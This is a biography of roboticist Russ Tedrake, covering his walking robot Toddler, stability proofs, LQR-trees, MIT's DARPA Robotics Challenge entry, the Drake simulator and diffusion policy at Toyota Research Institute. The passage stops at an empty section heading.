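# Russ Tedrake: a professional biography

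## Education and the robot that learned to walk, to 2005

Russ Tedrake is an American roboticist who studies how to control moving machines. He worked first on walking robots, then on small aircraft, and more recently on robot arms and hands. He is the Toyota Professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and runs Walden Robotics, which builds robots for factories. His CV from around 2012 covers his earlier posts, and The Robot Report (2026) covers the latest ones.

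- 1999: bachelor's degree in computer engineering, University of Michigan
- 2004: doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science, MIT
- 2004–2005: postdoctoral associate, MIT Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences
- 2005 onward: MIT faculty, with tenure from 2012
- 2016–2025: Toyota Research Institute (TRI), finally as senior vice president of large behavior models, which are large models that turn sequences of images into robot actions
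- January 2026 onward: co-founder and chief executive of Walden Robotics, which TRI spun out

Tedrake grew up near Detroit, where his father worked for General Motors. In Automated's podcast interview *Russ Tedrake on Why Physical AI May Finally Be Different* (2026), he recalled that his first automation job came in high school. A neighbor ran a small firm that improved the paint shops of local car plants, and Tedrake spent a summer writing code for it to control the airflow at Ford's Wayne Assembly Plant. He programmed the fans to turn off if anything went wrong, which seemed safe. Then somebody tripped over an Ethernet cable. The fans stopped, the paint booth warmed to 82 degrees, the temperature at which union rules let workers leave, and the production line stopped. According to the MIT News profile *Connoisseur of chaos* (2012), the stoppage lasted ten minutes, and the line manager reprimanded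 him for about two hours. The profile dates the job to the summer after his first year of college.

Tedrake expected to study mechanical engineering at Michigan but changed his mind in his first programming class. Undergraduates there had little chance to work on robot hardware, so he programmed artificial intelligence for video games with John Laird, which was the closest thing he could find. He also spent two summers at Microsoft, working first on an image viewer for mobile phones and then on game characters, and one at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, simulating networks of neurons. According to MIT News, he continued the neuron work for an extra semester at Michigan and earned a master's degree, but Tedrake lists only his bachelor's degree and doctorate on his MIT page, *Russ Tedrake*.

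### The Leg Lab and Sebastian Seung

MIT's main group for walking robots was the Leg Laboratory, which had built Marc Raibert's hopping machines in the 1980s. Gill Pratt, who ran the lab when Tedrake arrived, was about to leave and took no new students. Tedrake still spent time in its basement with Jerry Pratt, Dan Paluska and Pete Dilworth, and worked a little on two of its robots, M2 and a walking dinosaur called Troody.

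Tedrake's adviser was Sebastian Seung, a professor of brain science and physics, and Tedrake planned to study how people learn to walk. According to MIT News, the two found data on human walking hard to collect and even harder to interpret, so they decided to build walking robots and train those instead. In his doctoral thesis, *Applied Optimal Control for Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion* (2004), Tedrake traced the change to the day Seung suggested buying table-top machine tools for the lab, which "changed my entire research direction, and changed my life." The robot began as a weekend project that he and a friend, Matt Malchano, talked about for fun. Undergraduates did much of the building. Ming-fai Fong worked on the first versions, and Teresa Weirui Zhang was largely responsible for the final mechanical design. Fong writes in *Mechanical design of a simple bipedal robot* that the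 team called it Toddler because it would learn to walk, and admits that the name was premature.

### Stiff robots and ramp walkers

A control policy is the rule by which a robot turns what it senses into motor commands. In 2004 the most successful two-legged robot was Honda's ASIMO, which had a cautious policy. It followed a planned path while keeping the pressure under its foot near the middle of the sole, so that the foot stayed flat and the ankle could always push against the ground to correct an error. This worked on factory floors and stairs, but it limited the robot to 0.44 meters per second. A full battery lasted 26 minutes. Tedrake's thesis used an estimate that ASIMO was roughly 20 times less efficient than a walking human.

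People walk differently. Their feet roll, the pressure reaches the edge of the sole, and for part of each stride they give up some control, which they regain at the next footfall. A walking machine that does the same is underactuated, meaning its motors cannot directly command every part of its motion, so its controller must work with its natural dynamics. The usual methods for factory arms fail here because they rely on a motor at every joint and a base bolted to the floor, which let an arm follow any path within its reach. A biped has no fixed base, although ASIMO moves as though its foot were one.

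Tedrake started from the opposite extreme, the passive dynamic walker, a machine that walks down a gentle slope on gravity alone, with no motors or computer. Tad McGeer, an aeronautical engineer, introduced these machines to robotics in the late 1980s, drawing on children's walking toys. The walker loses some energy at each footfall and regains the same amount from the descent. Some have a strikingly human gait, but they stop on level ground.

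### Toddler

Toddler stands 44 centimeters tall and weighs about 2.9 kilograms, including its computer and batteries. It has two straight legs, a hip that swings freely, and large curved feet. Each ankle has two motors, one to roll the foot sideways and one to pitch it forward or back. The robot has four motors but nine degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), six at the joints and three in the orientation of the whole body.

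With its ankles locked at zero, Toddler is a passive walker that can walk down a slope with its computer off. When it is tilted sideways at the top of a ramp of 0.03 radians (under two degrees) and released, it rocks onto one foot, the other leg swings forward, and it rocks back, at 0.8 cycles per second. On level ground the rocking slowly dies away until the robot stands still, so the motors have to supply the energy that the slope otherwise provides.

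Tedrake first designed two controllers by hand. One drove the ankles with a sine wave slightly slower than Toddler's natural rocking, and the rocking synchronized with it. The other used an idea from Raibert's hopping robots and added a roughly fixed amount of energy on every cycle. When the body tipped past a set angle and speed, the ankle on that side gave a small push. Both controllers kept Toddler walking on flat ground. Under the sine-wave controller, small disturbances disrupted the rhythm, and the robot needed frequent restarts even in MIT's linoleum hallways. The second controller worked poorly when the floor changed to carpet or wooden tiles.

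### One measurement per cycle

To judge how well a gait recovers from a disturbance, Tedrake used a return map. He recorded the robot's state, meaning its angles and speeds, once per cycle at the same point in the cycle, and compared each record with the one before. The simplest example in the thesis is a wheel without a rim, rolling down a slope on its spokes. If $\omega_n$ is the wheel's turning speed just after the $n$th spoke lands, then

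$$\omega_{n+1} = \cos(2\alpha)\,\sqrt{\omega_n^2 + \frac{4g}{l}\,\sin\alpha\,\sin\theta}$$

where $l$ is the length of a spoke, $2\alpha$ the angle between neighboring spokes, $\theta$ the slope and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. The second term under the root is what the wheel gains by descending from one spoke to the next, and the cosine is the fraction of its speed that survives the landing. Take one-meter spokes 45 degrees apart on a slope of 0.08 radians. A wheel that starts at 2 radians per second has slowed to 1.61 at the next landing, then to 1.38 and 1.24, and it settles at about 1.10. A slightly slower start climbs to the same value. That speed is a fixed point of the map, a state that reproduces itself from one cycle to the next, and steady walking is the same kind of thing in more dimensions.

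No formula exists for Toddler's map, so Tedrake estimated it. He ran the robot from many starting states and fitted a matrix that predicts its deviation from the steady gait in each cycle, given the deviation in the cycle before. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is the factor that multiplies the slowest-decaying deviation each cycle. For passive walking on the ramp it was 0.88, so such a deviation takes more than five cycles to halve.

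### The learning rule

Reinforcement learning means improving a policy by trial and error against a numerical score. Toddler's score was a cost, which the computer worked out once per cycle:

$$c(n) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|x(n) - x_d|^2$$

Here $x(n)$ is the robot's state on the return map and $x_d$ is the state at the same point in the ramp gait. So the task was to reproduce the robot's existing slope walk on flat ground.

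Tedrake used an actor-critic algorithm in a form that Kimura and Kobayashi proposed in 1998. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates future cost, "telling you how well you're going to do," as Tedrake put it in a 2009 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare. The policy is a weighted sum with 35 weights $w_i$, each governing the ankle command for one small range of roll angle and roll speed. These weights all start at zero, which amounts to passive walking. The critic, $\hat J$, is a similar sum with 11 weights $v_i$ and depends only on roll speed.

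For each step $n$ the computer adds a small random number $z_i(n)$ to every policy weight and lets the robot take the step with the altered weights. It then makes four updates, which Tedrake, Zhang and Seung, in *Learning to Walk in 20 Minutes* (2005), give in essentially this form:

$$\delta(n) = c(n) + \gamma \hat J(x(n+1)) - \hat J(x(n))$$
$$e_i(n) = \gamma\, e_i(n-1) + b_i(n)\, z_i(n)$$
$$\Delta w_i(n) = -\eta_w\, \delta(n)\, e_i(n)$$
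$$\Delta v_i(n) = \eta_v\, \delta(n)\, \psi_i(x(n))$$

The critic's error, $\delta$, is the cost of this step plus the estimated cost of what follows, minus the critic's prediction. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later steps count. The eligibility trace $e_i$ is a fading record of the random changes to weight $i$, and $b_i$ is 1 if the policy used that weight during the step and 0 otherwise. The learning rates $\eta_w$ and $\eta_v$ set the size of the updates, and $\psi_i$ marks which of the critic's weights apply to the current state.

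If the noise raises one weight and the step has a lower cost than the critic predicted, $\delta$ is negative. The minus sign in the third line then makes the change positive, and the weight keeps part of its increase. If the cost is higher than predicted, the weight moves the other way. Any single update may be wrong, but on average the weights move toward lower cost.

The return map is a large part of why this took so few trials. Toddler's computer ran its control code 200 times a second, or about 250 times per cycle, and a learner that scored every command would have had to work out which ones had helped. Toddler's learner used one score per cycle, which applied to all the weights in use during the step. Success also reduced the distance from $x_d$ almost at once, so the algorithm hardly needed to look ahead, and it worked best with $\gamma$ between 0 and 0.2. All of this depended on the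 robot returning to the measuring point cycle after cycle before it had learned anything, which Toddler's mechanics ensured.

Tedrake also simplified the problem by hand. The policy had two inputs and one output, and the second ankle mirrored the first. An operator set the forward speed with a joystick, and a simple hand-written rule leaned the robot to match, so forward motion did not have to be learned. Before Tedrake added the critic, learning took so many trials that he could not be confident the policy was improving. When he erased a trained policy but kept the critic, the robot relearned in a minute or two.

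### What the robot did

Training started on flat ground from a blank policy. A script kicked the robot into a new random state every ten seconds, or sooner if it came to a halt. Within a minute Toddler's feet were clearing the ground on nearly every step, which is the minimal definition of walking for this machine. Within 20 minutes, or about 960 steps, it had settled into a robust gait. (Tedrake told Automated a slightly different version in 2026, in which the ramp came down little by little until the robot walked off the end of it.)

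| Controller | Trials | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, on a ramp | 63 | 0.88 |
| Hand-designed, sine wave | 89 | 0.80 |
| Hand-designed, feedback | 58 | 0.78 |
| Learned | 42 | 0.74 |

Lower values are better, and at 0.74 a deviation halves in a little over two cycles. But the learned controller's lead over the hand-designed feedback controller is small, given that the values were fitted to a few dozen noisy trials. The controllers' behavior in the hallway is more persuasive. The hand-designed controllers needed constant small corrections as the floor changed, while the learned one kept updating as it walked and often adjusted within a few steps.

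Learning probably contributed less than the phrase "learned to walk" suggests. The feet and the free hip already produced a stable gait, so most of the policies the algorithm could try led to walking or standing, and a single output was enough to stabilize a machine with nine degrees of freedom. A sine wave had already got the ramp walker to walk on the flat, although MIT News credits machine learning with that step. Learning made recovery faster and removed the need to retune the controller for each floor. Tedrake acknowledged that with more joints, it gets harder to tell which motor was responsible for a good step, and learning takes more trials.

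A second experiment in the thesis ran only in simulation. Tedrake added a small neural network to Raibert's controller for a one-legged hopper that Raibert had designed. After about a million simulated runs, the hopper could recover from a far wider range of starting positions. It did so by spinning its body almost a full turn around the hip, which was possible because the simulation did not model collisions between body and leg.

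### The *Science* paper

Two other robots based on ramp walkers took their first powered steps at about the same time, one built by Steve Collins and Andy Ruina at Cornell and the other by Martijn Wisse at Delft University of Technology. Tedrake and these three researchers published together in *Science* in 2005. *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* dates the first successful walk of a powered MIT prototype to June 2003, the Cornell robot's to July 2003 and the Delft robot's to July 2004. The four compare their approach to that of the Wright brothers, who mastered gliding before they added an engine, but say the comparison does not extend to the importance of the result.

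Toddler was the least efficient of the three robots. The usual measure of efficiency is the cost of transport, the energy a machine uses per unit of weight and distance. The Cornell robot's was 0.2 and Toddler's was 10.5, more than fifty times as high, mainly because Toddler was light and slow but carried a 700 MHz Pentium computer. Collins and colleagues write in the abstract that the robots use less energy than other powered robots, but the evidence for this comes from the other two machines, while Toddler's contribution was its learning. The researchers showed the robots at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that week, which led to headlines such as CBS News' *Metal Toddlers Take First Steps*.

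Reinforcement learning on real robots was rare then, and Tedrake remembers the common objection being that it would never scale. Some groups still train directly on the machine. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a four-legged robot to walk on grass, mulch and a hiking trail within 20 minutes. Most legged robots now learn in simulation, where engineers vary the terrain and physics so widely that the trained policy also works in the real world. Tedrake told Automated in 2026 that nobody had expected this to be so easy, and called it "just a huge result."

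Tedrake defended his thesis on August 30, 2004, then spent a year as a postdoctoral associate in Brain and Cognitive Sciences, according to MIT CSAIL's *Russ Tedrake*. In 2005 he became an assistant professor of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT.

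## The Robot Locomotion Group at MIT: research, students and honors

Tedrake's research group at MIT, the Robot Locomotion Group, is part of the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). According to his CV, he was an assistant professor for four years and became an associate professor in 2009. He received tenure on July 1, 2012, and became director of CSAIL's Center for Robotics that month. His CSAIL profile still listed him as director in 2021. He became a full professor on July 1, 2016.

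Tedrake became the first holder of the Toyota Professorship in the 2016–17 academic year, according to a report to MIT's president from the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. He was on leave that year, his first at TRI. He is a professor in the departments of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, Aeronautics and Astronautics (where he had a courtesy appointment from 2011), and Mechanical Engineering. The Electrical Engineering and Computer Science page in the MIT catalog listed him as on leave again in August 2026.

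### Proving that a controller works

The eigenvalues that Tedrake measured on Toddler, his learning biped, describe how fast a small deviation dies away. How hard a push the robot can take depends instead on the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which a controlled system is sure to return to its target. Simulation can test only some of those states. From about 2009 the group worked on ways to prove that the system returns from all of them at once.

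The proofs rely on Lyapunov functions, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. A pendulum with friction is the usual first example. Its exact path is complicated, but its energy keeps falling, so it must end up at rest. A Lyapunov function $V$ generalizes this idea of energy to other systems. It assigns each state $x$ a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else.

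Suppose the system, with its controller running, moves according to $\dot x = f(x)$, where the dot means rate of change. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, gives the following test. Pick a level $\rho$ and take the region of all states where $V(x) \le \rho$. If the region is bounded, and if

$$\dot V(x) = \frac{\partial V}{\partial x} f(x) < 0$$

at every state in it except the target, then every start in the region leads to the target. The system cannot leave, because $V$ would have to rise above $\rho$, and it cannot settle anywhere else, because $V$ is still falling there.

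Take a system with a single variable, $\dot x = -x + x^3$, and try $V = x^2$. Then

$$\dot V = 2x\,\dot x = 2x(-x + x^3) = -2x^2(1 - x^2)$$

This is negative for every nonzero $x$ between −1 and 1, which shows, without solving the equation of motion, that the system returns to zero from any start with $|x|$ below 1. In this case the bound is also exact. A system that starts at 1 stays there, and one that starts at 1.1 moves away, since $\dot x$ is then 0.231.

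With one variable, anyone can check the sign of $\dot V$ by eye. With ten it is very hard, even for a computer. Sum-of-squares optimization replaces the question with an easier one. If a polynomial equals a sum of squares of other polynomials, it can never be negative, and a computer can search for such a sum efficiently with a method called semidefinite programming. To restrict the test to the region, the computer also looks for a multiplier $\lambda(x)$, itself a sum of squares, that makes

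$$-\dot V(x) + \lambda(x)\,(V(x) - \rho)$$

a sum of squares. Inside the region $V - \rho$ is zero or negative, so the second term can only lower the total. If the total is still never negative, $-\dot V$ can't be negative there either. In the example, $\lambda = 2x^2$ works, and the whole expression reduces to $2(1-\rho)x^2$. That is a square for any $\rho$ up to 1. Above 1 no multiplier works, because the region then includes states where $V$ rises. A program can therefore raise $\rho$ until the search fails and keep the last region that passed. Tedrake's course code, which is on nbviewer, runs a variant of this calculation on the same example and checks that the computed limit is within 0.00001 of 1.

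A failed search doesn't show that a controller is unsafe. Some polynomials that are never negative cannot be written as sums of squares, and some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. Tedrake nevertheless found the method "surprisingly effective in practice." He thinks this is because when one function passes the test, many similar ones do too.

### LQR-trees

A region around a single target is often small. For instance, a pendulum with a weak motor can balance upright only if it starts near the top with little speed; from anywhere else, it has to swing back and forth first. In *LQR-Trees*, Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues (2009) cover the remaining states by joining many regions. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard controller that treats the motion near a chosen state as linear and balances error against motor effort. Its cost function is a good first guess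 for $V$.

The algorithm builds a tree backward from the goal:

1. It designs an LQR controller at the goal and computes the region in which that controller provably works.
2. It picks a random state. If a proven region already contains the state, it discards the state and picks another.
3. Otherwise it searches for a path from that state to any point on the tree. If it finds none, it drops the state for now.
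4. It designs a controller that follows the path, and computes a "funnel" around it, a moving region that ends inside a region proved earlier.
5. It adds the path and its funnel to the tree and goes back to step 2.

To use the tree, the robot finds a funnel that contains its current state and follows it into the next one, and so on to the goal. If a push knocks the robot out of the funnel, it looks for another.

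In simulation, the tree for the pendulum needed only 13 branches before 1,000 random states in a row fell inside it. An ordinary search tree, which plans paths without regions around them, had 5,600 nodes for the same problem. Each LQR-tree branch takes much longer to compute, so the time saved is less than those figures suggest. Tedrake and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, the tree eventually covers essentially every state from which the goal is reachable. MIT CSAIL's *Tedrake Receives Tenure* describes LQR-trees as one of his key theoretical results.

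But a proof of this kind covers only the model, not the real machine. The pendulum's equations, for example, contain a sine, which the algorithm replaced with a polynomial. Tedrake and colleagues did not bound the resulting error, though they judged the rest of the method cautious enough to make up for it. The real machine may also differ from its equations. If the engineer knows roughly by how much, the proof can allow for the difference, but the proven region will be smaller. If the example above becomes $\dot x = -x + \alpha x^3$, where $\alpha$ could be anything between 0.75 and 1.5, the proven region shrinks from $|x| < 1$ to $|x| < \sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82. The proof still does not account for effects left out of the model, such as a loose gear.

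Feet and hands pose a further problem because hitting the ground changes a robot's speed almost instantly. In *Stability Analysis and Control of Rigid-Body Systems with Impacts and Friction*, Posa, Tobenkin and Tedrake extended the sum-of-squares test to such collisions. The group also worked on aircraft. Rick Cory's doctoral thesis was about landing a small fixed-wing plane on a perch like a bird, which requires stalling the wings on purpose.

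### Team MIT in the DARPA Robotics Challenge

The group's largest project was MIT's entry in a competition for robots that could do emergency work in damaged reactor buildings. The US defense research agency DARPA set up the competition after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when radiation kept people out of such buildings. Tedrake led the MIT team, at first with his CSAIL colleague Seth Teller, who died in 2014. Scott Kuindersma, a postdoc, led the work on control, and Maurice Fallon, a research scientist, led the work on perception, according to the Robot Locomotion Group's *Group Members*.

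| Round | Tasks | MIT's points | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013, simulation | Driving, walking, connecting a hose | 34 of 60 | 3rd |
| December 2013, trials | Eight separate tasks, including a ladder and debris | 16 of 32 | 4th |
| June 2015, finals | Eight tasks in one run of up to an hour | 7 of 8 | 6th |

The simulation round won MIT the use of an Atlas, a hydraulic humanoid built by Boston Dynamics and nearly 1.9 meters tall. In the finals, the robot had to drive a small vehicle and get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, complete a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. It ran on batteries, without a safety rope, and its operators worked remotely over a deliberately unreliable connection.

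MIT's team posed almost every decision as an optimization problem. To plan a walk, an operator marked places on the ground, and an algorithm grew each into a large convex region free of obstacles. (A region is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) A second program then assigned each footstep to a region and chose its exact position. While the robot moved, a third program chose the joint accelerations, motor torques and contact forces together, hundreds of times a second. It followed the plan as closely as possible while obeying the laws of motion, staying within the motors' limits and keeping the feet from slipping. Because the robot's position and speed are fixed at any one instant, this problem is a quadratic program, a type that computers solve very fast.

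None of this came with a proof of the kind described above, because Atlas has far too many variables for sum-of-squares methods, but it worked on the real robot. MIT News' *EECS announces four faculty promotions* credits the team with making the robot walk autonomously over rough terrain and climb stairs. On the first day of the finals, the robot fell while getting out of the vehicle and damaged an arm. MIT's official time was 50 minutes and 25 seconds. Three teams scored all eight points, and the winner, KAIST of South Korea, had a robot that could kneel and roll on wheels. The team described its methods in *Optimization-based locomotion planning, estimation, and control design for the Atlas humanoid robot* (2016), which is among Tedrake's most cited papers, according to Academic Influence's *Russell Louis Tedrake*.

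### From footsteps to robot arms

The group later turned from walking to manipulation and kept using convex regions. To move a robot arm around a shelf, a planner must choose both which way to go around and the exact path to take. The first is a choice among separate options and the second is continuous, and the combination is usually hard to solve. A graph of convex sets lets the planner handle both together. The planner divides the arm's collision-free positions into convex regions, treats each region as a node in a network, and links regions that overlap. It then chooses the sequence of regions and the path through them in a single optimization.

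Savva Morozov, Tobia Marcucci and colleagues computed part of the answer in advance for a robot arm in a fixed environment. The Robot Locomotion Group reports that, for an arm with seven joints, their method found better paths than existing planners and ran up to a hundred times faster. Building the regions is the slow part, and the group has tried to speed it up in several recent papers.

In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining* (2025), Adam Wei, Abhinav Agarwal and colleagues studied how much simulated demonstrations help a real robot push an object across a table. The robot used diffusion policies, which learn from demonstrations how to turn random noise into a sequence of actions. The researchers tested more than 40 policies in over 800 trials on real hardware, and another 200 policies in simulation. Simulated data helped a great deal, especially when real data was scarce, but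 the gains leveled off at a limit that only more real data could raise. Accurate physics seemed to matter more than realistic images. Policies even did better when the simulated images looked a little different from real ones, apparently because they learned to tell the two apart. These results come from one simple task and may not carry over to others.

### Courses and textbooks

Tedrake first taught Underactuated Robotics in spring 2007, and it still runs in spring as course 6.8210. It covers underactuated machines such as Toddler, and in the textbook he writes that "underactuated" is "almost synonymous with 'interesting' in my vocabulary." His fall course, Robotic Manipulation (6.4210), is about how robots see, grasp and move objects.

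Each course has a free online textbook of the same name, which Tedrake keeps revising. Readers can run many of the examples in Drake, the open-source robotics software that his group started. Lecture videos for Underactuated Robotics are on YouTube. By 2016, thousands of students were following his courses on the online platform edX, according to MIT News.

### Students and colleagues

In 2008, Katie Byl became the first student to finish a doctorate with Tedrake. She studied walking on rough ground, where any robot will fall sooner or later, and worked out how to measure and extend the time before it does. She later became a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Tobia Marcucci, who developed graphs of convex sets for his 2024 doctorate, went to Amazon Robotics and then also joined the Santa Barbara faculty.

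Two of the students who worked on proofs also became professors. Anirudha Majumdar (2016), now at Princeton, computed a library of funnels in advance so that a small airplane could choose among them in flight to avoid obstacles. Michael Posa (2017), now at the University of Pennsylvania, worked on motions that involve contact, and this work included the collision proofs described earlier.

Pete Florence (2019) worked on robot vision. He and Lucas Manuelli trained a neural network to recognize the same point on an object from any angle, so that a robot could, for example, pick up a shoe by its tongue however the shoe was lying. Florence went to Google and later co-founded the robotics company Generalist AI.

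Zico Kolter, a postdoc in the group around 2012, worked with Tedrake on a controller for a very small wind turbine. Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Jacob Steinhardt was an undergraduate when he and Tedrake extended the Lyapunov test to systems with random disturbances, where it gives an upper limit on the chance that the system leaves a safe region within a set time. Steinhardt became a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that examines AI systems. Woody Hoburg, who was on the research staff and modeled the airflow around the perching plane, became a NASA astronaut and spent six months on the International Space Station in 2023.

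### Honors

Tedrake's main research awards all came early in his career:

- 2008: CAREER Award, National Science Foundation
- 2008: New Faculty Fellowship, Microsoft Research
- 2009: Young Faculty Award, DARPA

His teaching awards are all from MIT. The list combines his CV, Tedrake's MIT page and MIT EECS's *EECS 2024 Awards* (2024):

- 2008: Jerome H. Saltzer Award for undergraduate teaching
- 2012: Ruth and Joel Spira Award for Distinguished Teaching
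- 2021: Jamieson Teaching Award
- 2023: Teaching with Digital Technology Award
- 2024: School of Engineering Distinguished Educator Award
- 2024: EECS Digital Innovation Award

Tedrake shared the paper prizes with his co-authors, who were mostly his students and postdocs. MIT AeroAstro lists the prizes up to 2013, and the Robot Locomotion Group lists the later ones. The 2009 prize was probably for *LQR-Trees*, because it is the only paper on Tedrake's CV from that year's conference.

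| Year | Prize | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Best paper, Robotics: Science and Systems | *LQR-Trees* (an earlier, shorter version) |
| 2013 | Best paper, International Conference on Robotics and Automation | *Control Design along Trajectories with Sums of Squares Programming* |
| 2013 | Best paper, Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control | *Lyapunov Analysis of Rigid Body Systems with Impacts and Friction via Sums-of-Squares* |
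| 2018 | Best paper, Conference on Robot Learning; Amazon Robotics best technical paper | *Dense Object Nets* |
| 2022 | Outstanding paper, Workshop on the Algorithmic Foundations of Robotics | *Finding and Optimizing Certified, Collision-Free Regions in Configuration Space for Robot Manipulators* |
| 2022 | Outstanding paper, International Conference on Machine Learning | *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* |
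| 2023 | Best paper of the year, IEEE technical committee on model-based optimization for robotics | *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* |

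## Toyota Research Institute, 2016 to 2025: from simulation to large behavior models

In January 2016, Toyota set up the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), a company for research on artificial intelligence and robotics. Toyota's *$1 Billion Investment Over the Next Five Years* (2015) announced TRI's budget and its first two offices, near Stanford and MIT. TRI's chief executive is Gill Pratt, the former head of MIT's Leg Laboratory.

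Pratt joined DARPA in 2010. After the March 2011 earthquake, he spent a week on the phone trying to get robots to the Fukushima reactors, but they did not arrive before the explosions. In a speech that Toyota (2015) published, he said this failure inspired the DARPA Robotics Challenge, in which Tedrake led MIT's team. Pratt moved to Toyota in September 2015. He gave TRI three goals: cars that avoid accidents whatever the driver does, cars that everyone can use, and robots that help old people stay in their own homes.

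Tedrake was one of TRI's first employees. On January 5, 2016, Toyota (2016) named him to the technical team, responsible for simulation and control. He worked part time and kept his post at MIT, a short walk from TRI's Cambridge office. He returned to teaching after his year of leave in 2016–17.

By about 2020, when the podcaster Lex Fridman interviewed him, Tedrake was vice president of robotics research. He ran the simulation team and research on manipulation and soft robots. He still had the title in October 2024, but by August 2025 he was senior vice president of large behavior models. Toyota Research Institute's *Dr. Russ Tedrake* lists that post as current, but it is out of date. The Robot Report's *Russ Tedrake to unveil stealth AI startup at Robotics Summit* (2026) called him a former senior vice president in March 2026.

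### Drake

Tedrake and his students began work on Drake, their open-source robotics software, in 2005. He later shared it with his Underactuated Robotics class because students were spending most of their final projects getting a basic simulation to run. During the DARPA challenge, Drake was still mostly MATLAB code, and the servers that built it were stacked in his office. In MIT CSAIL's *Drake* (2022), Tedrake says he saw TRI's founding as "a chance to finally get to mature code."

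Drake has three main parts. One calculates how connected bodies move under forces. Another lets an engineer combine models of a robot, its sensors and its controller into one system. The third passes optimization problems, such as planning footsteps, to programs that solve them. *Drake: Model-Based Design and Verification for Robotics* describes most robot simulators as black boxes that take commands and return sensor readings. Drake also gives users the structure of the equations relating the two. For example, a planner can get the exact effect of a small change in one motor's torque, and a user can check whether the equations are polynomial, which the group's stability proofs require.

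Contact between a hand and an object is especially hard to simulate. Let $\phi$ be the gap between two rigid surfaces and $\lambda$ the force pushing them apart. Then

$$\phi \ge 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \phi\,\lambda = 0$$

The surfaces cannot overlap, and they can push but not pull. They push only when the gap between them is zero, so the force starts abruptly. Friction adds a second abrupt change, because a surface sticks until the sideways force reaches a limit and then slides. The forces depend on how the objects move and the motion depends on the forces, so the simulator has to solve for every contact at once. The equations sometimes have no solution, or several, and a solver may stop at an answer that violates the laws of physics. One remedy is a convex approximation, which computers solve much more reliably but which gets some of the sliding slightly wrong.

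A simulator that lets objects touch only at single points misses the way a soft fingertip resists twisting. In *A pressure field model for fast, robust approximation of net contact force*, Elandt, Drumwright and colleagues (2019) gave each object an imaginary internal pressure, which they computed in advance. When two objects overlap slightly, the contact patch is the surface where their pressures are equal, and adding up the pressure over that patch gives the total force and torque. Andy Ruina, Tedrake's co-author on the *Science* paper, also co-wrote this one. TRI later adapted the model to run in real time and added it to Drake.

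Professional engineers did much of the work to make Drake dependable. Michael Sherman has led the physics team since early 2016, according to Toyota Research Institute's *Michael Sherman*, and had already written simulators for engineering firms and for the study of human movement. Kitware's *Continuous Testing Drives Innovation with Drake Robotics Software* describes a program of over 500,000 lines, to which developers made about 130 changes a month. Every change must pass automatic tests. Some compare Drake's answers with exact solutions to problems such as the motion of a tumbling satellite, and others check that energy stays constant when it should. Kitware considers Drake more reliable than its rivals, but Kitware is also the contractor that runs the tests. It names Amazon and the robotics company Dexai as users, and Tedrake's manipulation course and Michael Posa's laboratory also use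 Drake.

### Diffusion policy

Simulation and planning both need a model of the object, but cloth and liquids are very hard to model. TRI's robotics group therefore turned to learning from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and a neural network learns to produce similar motions directly from camera images, so nobody has to describe the object in equations. In Toyota's *New Generative AI Technique Brings Researchers One Step Closer*, Tedrake said that even a year earlier he would not have predicted such dexterity. He was most excited by "the rate and reliability with which we can add new skills."

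The technique was diffusion policy, which borrows its method from AI image generators. Cheng Chi of Columbia University was the first author and Shuran Song the last. Tedrake was one of four authors from TRI, with Siyuan Feng, Eric Cousineau and Benjamin Burchfiel. As Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, describe it, training and use go as follows:

1. A person demonstrates the task while a computer records the images and the robot's motions.
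2. The computer takes a short sequence of recorded actions and adds random noise, at a strength it also picks at random.
3. A network receives the noisy actions, the noise level and the images from that moment, and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared error of this estimate.
4. To act, the robot starts from a sequence of pure noise. The network estimates the noise in it, the computer subtracts part of that estimate, and the two steps repeat until a clean sequence remains.
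5. The robot carries out the first part of the sequence, looks again, and generates a new one.

Each round of step 4 computes

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\,\big(A^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + z\big)$$

where $A^k$ is the action sequence with $k$ rounds still to go, $O$ the robot's observations, $\varepsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate of the noise, and $z$ a little fresh noise. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the size of the step. With a faster variant that leaves out $z$, ten rounds were enough on a real robot and took a tenth of a second.

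The method works well on tasks that have several good solutions. Suppose a robot has to get around a block, and half the demonstrators went left (−1) and half went right (+1). A network trained to predict a single action with the smallest squared error will output the average, 0, and the robot will drive into the block. Now add noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the demonstrated actions. If the noisy value is $x$, the best estimate of the original action is $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$. For $x = 0.3$, the estimate is 0.07 when $\sigma = 2$, almost midway between left and right, and 0.83 when $\sigma = 0.5$, much closer to right. As the noise level falls, the estimate moves to one side, and the random start determines which. The robot then carries out several actions before replanning, so it is less likely to switch back and forth between left and right.

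In 2023, diffusion policy beat the best earlier methods by an average of 46.9 percent over 15 tasks. That figure is mainly of historical interest now because those methods are long out of date. TRI has since extended the technique from one task to hundreds.

### Testing large behavior models

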